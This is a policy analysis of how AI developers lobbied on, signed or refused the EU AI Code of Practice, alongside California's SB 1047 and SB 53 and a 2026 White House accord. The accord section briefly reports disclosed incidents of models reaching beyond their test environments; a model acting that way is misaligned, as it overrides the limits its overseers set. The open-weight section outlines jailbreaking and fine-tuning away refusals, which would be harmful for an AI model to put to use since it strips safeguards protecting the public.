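None of the public papers directly objects to using state-of-the-art safeguards, but the companies did object to particular requirements that would have worked in a similar way. For example, the second draft called for confidential computing (keeping data encrypted while a chip processes it) "once available and practical". The joint paper complained that future requirements of this kind create uncertainty. A company cannot know in advance when it will have to adopt the new technique, but any duty to keep up with the state of the art creates the same uncertainty.

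Microsoft proposed relying on existing security standards where feasible, such as ISO 27001 and the catalogue of controls published by the US standards agency NIST. Companies in many industries use these standards, and auditors know how to check them. The standards are closer to what the final Code calls best practice than to the forefront of research. Microsoft argued that detailed rules would lock in today's methods and discourage better ones. This is a good argument against a fixed list of safeguards, but a much weaker one against a duty to use the best safeguards available, because what that duty requires changes as safeguards improve.

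The companies' requests for proportionality mostly concerned documents. They asked for fewer reports, broad ranges instead of exact figures, and less disclosure of trade secrets. Google wanted every transparency requirement to be proportionate, necessary and tied to an explicit objective in the Act. The final Code's recital on proportionality likewise emphasises the level of detail in documents and reports. None of the public papers proposes how much a company should have to spend to remove a given amount of risk, which is the question ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") addresses.

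They also barely mention a clause that the drafters cut from Commitment II.6 between the third draft and the final text. It would have required companies to "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". In April, Microsoft asked the drafters to merge II.6 with three other commitments, including the security commitment (II.7), because they overlapped, but it did not mention the clause. The drafters shortened II.6 and kept it separate from II.7, so Microsoft's request does not explain the deletion. A company may have asked for it in a workshop or an unpublished submission, or the drafters may have decided on their own to cut the clause to simplify the text.

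### Did the companies have privileged access?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving the developers far more access than anyone else. Drawing on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, they reported that model developers met the experts who chaired the drafting groups in dedicated workshops, while about 350 other organisations attended large online meetings. Fifteen US companies were invited to the workshops, nearly half of the total, along with European ones such as Mistral. Participants in the large meetings could not unmute themselves, but typed questions into a polling tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, but sources said controversial ones sometimes went unaddressed.

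Civil society organisations got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission had promised in December to share minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants "to maintain transparency", but according to the report's sources, it did not.

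The two groups also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the think tank CEPS had corporate members including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which is less influential than drafting but still affects what the drafters read.

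The Commission had not replied to the groups' questions when they published. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that by June the groups were preparing a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its earlier statements, the closest the Commission came to a defence was to say that it had announced the workshops openly and that the drafters also heard from working groups, member states and the European Parliament. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

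The workshops can also be defended on practical grounds, because the developers knew how their models worked and a voluntary code would have achieved little if none of them had signed it. But the need for their signatures gave the developers leverage. One civil society representative told the two groups that the drafters had to offer the companies "enough to get them to sign".

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the most serious allegation on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text in the last months of drafting. The clause on further reduction disappeared in those months, which are also the period with the fewest public documents. No public evidence connects the clause's removal to the alleged access. If the allegation is true, the companies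 were able to comment on wording that other participants could not see.

The developers' better access is easier to show than what they gained from it. The drafters refused the companies' main request on safety, which was to make external assessment optional. Yet Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" in the final Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) also found the final version simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but still complained that the testing duties were very extensive and vaguely worded.

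### The terms on which they signed

OpenAI was among the first to announce that it would sign. In its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it said it would sign only if the AI Board approved the current version, which protected it against late changes. The Board later confirmed that the Code was adequate. OpenAI presented the Code as reinforcing things it already did, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting test results for its major models. Most of the announcement is about data centres, education and start-ups.

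Anthropic gave the warmest endorsement. It said that the Code advanced principles it had long supported, and that the safety frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It also asked for flexibility, citing as a useful example a recent change to its policy that clarified which attackers its security standard for more dangerous models had to keep out. A company can learn from experience that a safeguard is aimed at the wrong threat, but it can also use a clarification to make its own standard easier to meet. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to record and justify such a change.

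Anthropic added that the industry was still developing best practices for assessing systemic risks, and it saw a critical role for "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum". Anthropic founded the Forum with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. If the Forum's guidance comes to define best practice under the Code, the signatories will have written much of the standard that the AI Office uses to judge them.

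Google signed with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final version was better than the early drafts, but it remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow down European AI. It cited departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The copyright concern is unrelated to safety, while the one about approvals could be related, although the Code does not require the AI Office's permission to release a model. Google did not ask for a different limit on risk or for weaker safeguards.

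Microsoft had signed by 31 July. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that day that Mistral had also confirmed its commitment. Amazon is also on the Commission's list of signatories.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were an overreach, as The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The Commission therefore requires xAI to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. On acceptable risk and safeguards, xAI accepted exactly the same text as Anthropic and Google.

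In their announcements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not discuss what level of risk they consider acceptable or whether they should reduce risks below that level. They endorsed safety and transparency in general terms and commented specifically only on flexibility, innovation and cost.

European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code:

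- **Large US developers and technology companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

xAI's partial signature comes on top of these. Meta is absent, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The list has changed over time: the European Commission had 28 full signatories on it in April 2026, eight of which, all little-known, have since gone. The number of signatures is a poor guide to how many companies follow the safety chapter, because that chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

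### What signing commits a company to

A signatory can cite the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, whereas a company that has not signed must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. The Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

In return, signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, calls these choices "go/no-go decisions". Several signatories already had a similar rule in their own frameworks, but those were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its framework without answering to a regulator. Under the Code, a signatory has to justify its decisions to the AI Office.

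A company that signs the Code still chooses its own limit, safety margin and safeguards. The AI Office could challenge the company's reasons, but the Code contains no number for the office to enforce.

The Code itself is not law either. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in a client briefing that the Code describes itself as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". A company that breaks a promise in the Code has not necessarily broken the AI Act, though it may have lost its easiest way to show compliance. The Commission can fine companies that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave it this power from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

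The phrase "without creating new ones" could help either side in a dispute. A company could argue that a strict reading of the Code is wrong because it would create a new duty. The AI Office could answer that the duty was already in Article 55 and that the Code only spells it out. Signatories can also try to settle such questions before a dispute arises, through the Signatory Taskforce they have set up to encourage consistent application of the Code. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, so signatories can regularly discuss with their regulator what words like "appropriate" require.

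## Why did Meta refuse to sign the EU Code?

Of the five best-known frontier developers, only Meta has signed no part of the EU Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text appeared. He claimed that the Code creates legal uncertainty, goes beyond the AI Act, and will hold back AI in Europe. The claim about the Act matters most for acceptable risk, because if it is true of the Code's safety rules, a company can obey European law without setting risk acceptance criteria or withholding a model that fails them.

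### From the drafts to the refusal

Meta had opposed the Code for months. On 4 February 2025, when the drafters had published only two drafts, Kaplan called it "unworkable and infeasible" at a Meta event in Brussels and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", as Stieffatre (2025) reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*. Nover, in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, quoted him slightly differently, as saying that the rules imposed "technically infeasible requirements". Neither quoted him naming a particular requirement.

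From May 2025, Meta's German subsidiary also lobbied against the timetable of the Act itself. It sent papers to two ministries and members of parliament, according to the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2026). The subsidiary wanted the EU to pause implementation of the Act and make it more consistent with EU copyright law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

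By July, Kaplan's objection was mainly legal. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quoted him as saying that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that this "over-reach" would hold back frontier AI in Europe and hurt local companies hoping to build products with it. Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) and ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported the same two legal objections. In the passages these outlets quoted, Kaplan did not repeat his complaint about open-source models.

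He did not mention the safety chapter in those passages either. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and his words could apply to any of them. Companies can sign the chapters separately, and xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Meta's decision not to do the same shows that it was unwilling to commit to that chapter, but not which part of it, if any, Meta found unacceptable.

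On 5 September 2025, Meta's subsidiary sent Germany's economy ministry a three-page paper. According to the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026), the subsidiary wanted the Commission to revise and harmonise the Code and related documents on the AI Act, data protection and online platforms. The descriptions in the German filings mention copyright, data protection and platform law, but not acceptable risk, safeguards or outside testing. Each is only a sentence or two long, so the omission is weak evidence that Meta cared less about the safety rules.

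### Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

Stieffatre noted that eight technology lobby groups had made the same argument to the Commission in January 2025, before Kaplan did. Google had also made it about the second draft, before signing the final version. The table compares the Code's main safety requirements with the closest wording in the Act.

| Requirement in the Code | Closest wording in the Act |
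|---|---|
| Set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (Article 55) |
| Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No such duty on companies, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn (Article 93) |
| Evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods | Protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (Article 55) |
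| Use state-of-the-art methods to work out how harm might happen and how likely it is | A duty to "assess" risks, with no standard for the methods (Article 55) |
| Bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions | "Internal or independent external testing", as appropriate (Recital 114) |

The best argument for Meta's position on acceptance criteria is that the Act includes an acceptance test in Article 9 but not in Article 55. Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires measures to ensure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". A court could infer that legislators left a similar test out of Article 55 on purpose.

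The Code's defenders can answer that "mitigate" makes little sense without some idea of how much mitigation is enough. Suppose a model can help novices make a known pathogen, and its developer installs a filter that blocks half of the dangerous requests. The filter literally mitigates the risk, but if that were sufficient, a company could satisfy Article 55 with a token safeguard. EU courts interpret a provision by its context and purpose as well as its wording, and one stated purpose of the Act is a high level of protection for health and safety. A court would therefore probably expect the developer to explain why blocking half of the requests was enough.

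Article 56 also supports the Code. It instructs the AI Office to have codes of practice cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, taking into account how severe and probable those risks are. Legislators left the detail to the codes, so one would expect a code to be more specific than Article 55. If they expected the Code's drafters to supply an acceptance test, its absence from Article 55 is weaker evidence against the Code.

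This argument justifies *some* standard for how much mitigation is enough, but not every feature of the Code's method. Article 55 does not require a developer to define capability tiers, choose a safety margin or write down its criteria before testing a model. A developer could instead justify each decision separately. That would make it easier to adjust the standard to suit a model the developer already wanted to release, which is a good reason to prefer the Code's method.

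A duty not to proceed is harder to find in the Act, which has no general system of advance approval for these models. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Meta could argue that legislators gave this decision to a regulator, whereas signatories to the Code have to make it themselves before any regulator has raised a concern.

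But if no available safeguard reduces a severe risk enough, the only mitigation left is to keep the model off the market, so the Act's duty to mitigate implies a duty not to release it. This is less clear for milder risks, because a risk can exceed the limit a developer has set for itself without being so severe that the Act forbids the release. Article 55 also covers risks from the *development* of a model, so the Code does not exceed the Act merely by applying its rule before release.

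The Act itself requires developers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods, and the Code extends this standard to the rest of the risk assessment. This is a modest step, since an evaluation is of little use if the developer then guesses at the harm that could follow. The Code's commitment on mitigation does not expressly require state-of-the-art safeguards, so Meta cannot object to that commitment on this ground.

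Kaplan's best example would have been outside evaluators, which the Code normally requires but Recital 114 treats as optional. Google and Microsoft also made this objection, but both signed.

A code can be adequate and still ask for more than the law does, so the official confirmation that the Code is "adequate" does not refute Kaplan. A company that follows the Code's rule on outside evaluators may well exceed what Article 55 requires. The Code can lawfully go further than the Act because signing it is voluntary.

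Kaplan's claim is therefore partly right. The Code goes beyond the Act's wording on outside testing and in much of its procedure. But "far beyond" is an exaggeration on acceptable risk, because any serious attempt to mitigate a risk involves deciding when it is low enough, and sometimes deciding not to release the model.

### Legal uncertainty and European competitiveness

Kaplan did not say which legal uncertainties he had in mind. The Code does leave signatories to work out for themselves what vague terms such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" mean. But a company that refuses to sign has only Article 55 to go by, which is vaguer still, and forgoes the extra legal certainty that the European Commission promises signatories.

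Kaplan did not make the better version of this argument in the quoted passages. A signatory makes dozens of specific written promises, and it cannot be sure how the AI Office will treat a broken promise if the company has arguably still obeyed the Act. A company that has not signed has less guidance about what the law requires, but it has made none of these promises, so a regulator has fewer statements to hold against it.

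Kaplan attributed the warning about European AI to "these businesses", apparently meaning the companies behind an open letter earlier that month. In that letter, the chief executives of 44 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas, asked the Commission to delay the AI Act for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment (SiliconANGLE, *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act*, 2025). They were asking for a delay to the Act, which binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code. To show that the *Code* would throttle European AI, Kaplan needed to identify burdens that the Act alone would not impose. Mistral, one of the 44 companies, still signed the Code.

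Meta has sometimes released products late in Europe or withheld them. Chris Yiu, a public policy director at the company, blamed strict regulation for the slow arrival of its AI-enabled Ray-Ban glasses, according to Nover. The licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in April 2025, excluded individuals and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products built on the models. Both examples support the claim that companies hold products back from heavily regulated markets. Neither is evidence about the Code, because both came before its text was final and before the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect.

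### Are the safeguards harder to build for open-weight models?

Kaplan did not explain in February 2025 which hurdles open-source models would face. One possible hurdle is Measure 5.1 of the final Code, which calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, in which users find prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and fine-tuning attacks, in which they retrain the model to remove those restrictions. The following analysis examines that requirement and does not claim to explain Meta's reasons.

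A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking harmful prompts and answers with separate filters, and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. For example, if attackers sent 1,000 dangerous requests, the model might refuse 900 and a filter might catch 95 of the remaining 100, so five would get through.

Now suppose the company publishes the model's parameters. An attacker can run a copy without the filter, so 100 requests succeed. The attacker can also fine-tune the copy on examples of a model answering dangerous questions, which changes the parameters that produced the refusals. If this removes every refusal, all 1,000 requests succeed. The company cannot see the attack or close the attacker's account. If it discovers the weakness later, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people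 have already downloaded.

Some protection can survive the publication of a model's weights. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model may never learn it. An attacker then has to find that material and train the model on it, which is harder than training the model to stop refusing. But removing data is less precise than training a model to refuse, because the same biology can be useful for both vaccines and weapons. An attacker may also be able to supply the missing facts in a prompt.

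Measure 5.1 requires signatories to take the model's "release and distribution strategy" into account. For open-weight models, a strict reading of this fits the rest of the Code better than a lenient one. The safeguards have to make the risk acceptable, and a developer that releases weights anyone can fine-tune should expect some people to do so. A developer might still read the measure as lenient, since nobody can expect open-weight models to have server-side filters.

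However, the Code does not prohibit open-weight releases. A model with no dangerous capabilities doesn't need safeguards that withstand fine-tuning if the developer has tested what the model could do after an attacker retrained it. The duty to protect parameters from theft ends once the developer publishes them. The Code also suggests withholding the parameters at first as one form of staged access. Compliance is hardest for a model that is both highly capable and open, which is also where a failure would do the most harm.

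Refusing to sign does not free Meta from having to mitigate the risks of a copy that someone else has altered. The Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties under Article 53, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 55 has no exception for open weights.

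### What does refusing to sign change?

Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI or Google, but it has to demonstrate compliance differently. The Act requires companies that follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta has to do this for safety, transparency and copyright, while xAI has to do it only for transparency and copyright.

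Meta could, for example, submit its own safety framework with its test results and a description of its safeguards. It could also rely on its own staff for testing and argue that this satisfies Article 55, or decide case by case whether a risk is low enough instead of using the Code's tiers. It would have to defend each departure from the Code to the AI Office.

In practice, the Code may still influence what Meta has to show. On the day Kaplan announced the refusal, the Commission published guidelines in which it suggested that companies outside the Code compare their own measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. It also warned them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers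 to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

That phrase goes further than the Act, which requires alternative means of complying with the Act itself, not with the Code's chapters. If the AI Office treated every departure from the Code as a shortcoming, the voluntary Code would become nearly compulsory, and Kaplan's complaint about scope would be much stronger. Meta could then contest the office's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice might have to decide how much risk reduction Article 55 requires. A signatory could make the same argument, but it would be more awkward after promising to follow the Code.

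Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the Act, it must take into account any commitments a company made in a code of practice when setting a fine. Meta has no commitments under this Code to cite in its favour.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, but she did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The public therefore does not know whether Meta received a request or how it justifies its safeguards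 to the office.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply, but Meta's newer models do not get this extra time.

### Has Meta changed its position?

Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. Its German subsidiary sent further papers to the digital ministry in February and March 2026. On 31 August, four weeks after enforcement began, the Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) still listed the subsidiary's call for a pause in the Act. The subsidiary states there that it also represents its affiliated companies' interests.

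Meta has accepted a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). That code is about telling people when AI has produced what they are reading or watching, and commits Meta to nothing on systemic risk. Still, Meta's acceptance shows that it is willing to sign some of the Commission's voluntary codes.

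Meta's approach to open weights has changed more. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, as a closed model. In September it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3, Constantin reported. In October it released the more capable Muse Wonder through a developer API without saying whether it would publish the weights. By then it had published the weights of a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026).

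Constantin writes that Meta's obligations under the AI Act depend on whether it releases Muse Wonder's parameters. That decision affects the documentation duties only if the model does not pose systemic risk, and a model that Meta ranks alongside ChatGPT and Claude probably does. The decision matters more for the safeguards. As long as Muse Wonder stays closed, Meta can use the same filters and account controls as its competitors, and the problem of fine-tuned copies does not prevent it from signing the safety chapter.

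## How did developers answer British and American proposals?

Britain and the United States have mostly asked developers for promises, which developers have accepted more readily than outside standards. In 2024, Meta and its competitors promised the British and South Korean governments that they would withhold a model if they could not make its risks tolerable. The same companies objected to a California bill that would have let a court decide what was tolerable, and Meta would not sign the EU Code in 2025.

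### Britain's request and the Seoul commitments

Developers made their first promises to the US government. In the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* of July 2023, seven companies agreed to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, but they did not agree on a test result that would stop a release.

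That autumn the British government asked the same seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine subjects, including testing, security and "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for what became safety frameworks. The government published its own list of suggested practices alongside the replies on 27 October, so the replies do not respond to the list's suggestion that developers reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

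On capability scaling, Anthropic had published a framework a month earlier, under which it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI described a "risk-informed development policy" that it was still writing, and it published a first version in December under another name. Google DeepMind's framework followed in May 2024 and Meta's in February 2025. So most of the companies described how they managed risk in general, without a rule for deciding when a model was too dangerous.

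OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul text, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may define them by a model's capabilities or by estimates of risk, among other things. The promise to stop is firm, but a company can decide how dangerous a model has to be before the promise applies. The commitments include no legal penalty for breaking them.

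### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have made a similar promise enforceable. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such harm. Developers defined the Seoul thresholds themselves, but under SB 1047 a court would have had to decide any dispute over whether a risk was unreasonable.

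The version before the legislature that July also required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could sue over a deficient protocol before anyone was hurt.

Anthropic objected to this combination in a letter to Wiener on 23 July. It said it would support the bill if he amended it, and its main request was to narrow what it called "pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the state to act only against developers that had no protocol, broke their protocol, or made materially false statements about it, unless a catastrophe had occurred or was imminent. Each developer would decide what its protocol contained. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

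Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the bill's proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, because it thought nobody yet knew the best practices. Its own framework was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. It feared that a state agency would write rules before researchers had worked out which ones helped.

But a developer that cannot give reasonable assurance about a catastrophic risk has a reason to wait, whether or not the field is young.

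Liability after the event can also give a company too little reason to buy safeguards, because the company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $500 billion disaster. It is worth buying because it prevents $500 million a year in expected losses. But if the developer could pay at most $100 billion in damages, the safeguard would save it only $100 million a year, so the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough to make it buy the safeguard.

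Meta and Google also wrote to Wiener with objections. Meta complained that the bill relied on standards that did not exist, and that its liability provisions would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models. Anthropic raised a similar objection about standards, but proposed instead that developers write their own protocols and be held responsible for the results.

Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's requests in August. He removed the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and limited most civil penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. The bill still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and still required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It also required them to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from standard-setting bodies, but not to follow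 them.

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law. In one well-known version, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Under this cost-benefit test, a developer could omit some safeguards that ALARP would require without being negligent.

Industry practice is also not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. A developer that did only what its competitors did could have lost a similar case under SB 1047, so "reasonable care" could have required more than best practice.

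On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. OpenAI was disputing who should make the rules, so its letter is poor evidence of whether it would have accepted the same limit on risk from Congress.

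Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

### Federal guidance on misuse

Meanwhile, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, was writing voluntary guidance. NIST published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024. The draft advised developers to decide in advance how much misuse risk they would tolerate, and to deploy a model only once they had managed that risk. Like the Seoul commitments, it let developers set their own level of acceptable risk.

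More than 70 experts and organisations commented on the first draft of NIST's guidance. The second draft, published in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from existing tools. It also added advice on applying the guidance proportionately to open models. NIST attributed the changes to feedback in general, so it is unclear from its announcement how much developers influenced them. The emphasis on marginal risk could matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release a model. If criminals already have a 10-in-1,000 chance of causing some disaster and a new model would raise it to 11 in 1,000, the developer might report only the added risk of 1 in 1,000.

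### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. SB 53's approach is close to what Anthropic had requested in July 2024 for the period before any harm occurs.

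Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, before the legislature passed it. It still preferred a federal law but said AI development would not pause until Washington agreed on one. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures. Anthropic also argued that, without such a law, competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as their models grew more powerful. SB 53 makes such cuts visible by requiring a developer that materially changes its published framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

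In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had recently announced that it would sign the Code, so it would probably have qualified.

The Code is stricter than SB 53 in one important respect, because signatories may proceed with a model only if they find the risks acceptable, so OpenAI was not simply asking for a weaker standard. But its proposal depended on a company signing the Code, and a company can sign without complying. Signatories also justify their decisions mainly to the AI Office in Brussels, so Californians would have had to rely on a foreign regulator to notice a breach. SB 53 instead makes developers publish their frameworks and lets California's attorney general enforce them.

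The final law does not give OpenAI this exemption. It lets the state accept equivalent federal rules, but only for reporting safety incidents. A developer must describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. It can cite the EU Code there, but it must still publish the framework and follow it.

Publishing one's own criteria is a much lighter duty than meeting an outside standard. If one developer tolerated a 1-in-500 annual chance of a disaster and another tolerated 1 in 50,000, both would comply with SB 53 by publishing their limits and staying below them, although the first would accept 100 times as much risk. The state could fine the second for exceeding 1 in 50,000 even if its model were far safer than the first developer's. A careful company therefore has some reason to promise less than it intends to do.

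The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no corresponding limit on how probable such an incident may be. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire an auditor. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030.

Publishing frameworks still has some value because customers, journalists and courts can compare them, and an unusually lenient limit may embarrass the company that wrote it. How useful the comparison is depends partly on California. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) argue that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

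OpenAI continued to press for federal rules. Its *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, says that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence. This is a strong argument against letting developers set the limit on acceptable risk entirely by themselves. The chance that a model contributes to a biological attack depends partly on who is planning one, and an intelligence agency may know that when the developer does not.

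### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI, and is Trump's preferred name for it. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord's four commitments appear under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

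Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should establish:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
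- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

None of the four commitments sets a level of acceptable risk, names a safeguard, or sets a standard that safeguards must meet. None includes a promise to withhold a model, which every signatory except Nvidia had made in Seoul.

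The accord comes close to a substantive standard when it says that companies should "ensure" that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Read literally, this allows no such incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, so the signatories knew that they were not already meeting this standard. But the accord sets no consequence for failure, and "unintended" depends on what the company intended. The clause also covers only one kind of harm.

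The other phrase, the promise to remediate "identified issues", could support a continuing duty to reduce risk, since it applies whether or not a company has exceeded some limit. But each company decides what counts as an issue and when it has fixed it. If a filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests, one company may treat this as a fault and another as normal performance.

The following table compares the accord with the earlier proposals.

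| Proposal | Who sets the limit on risk? | Must the developer withhold a model that exceeds it? | Outside check | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
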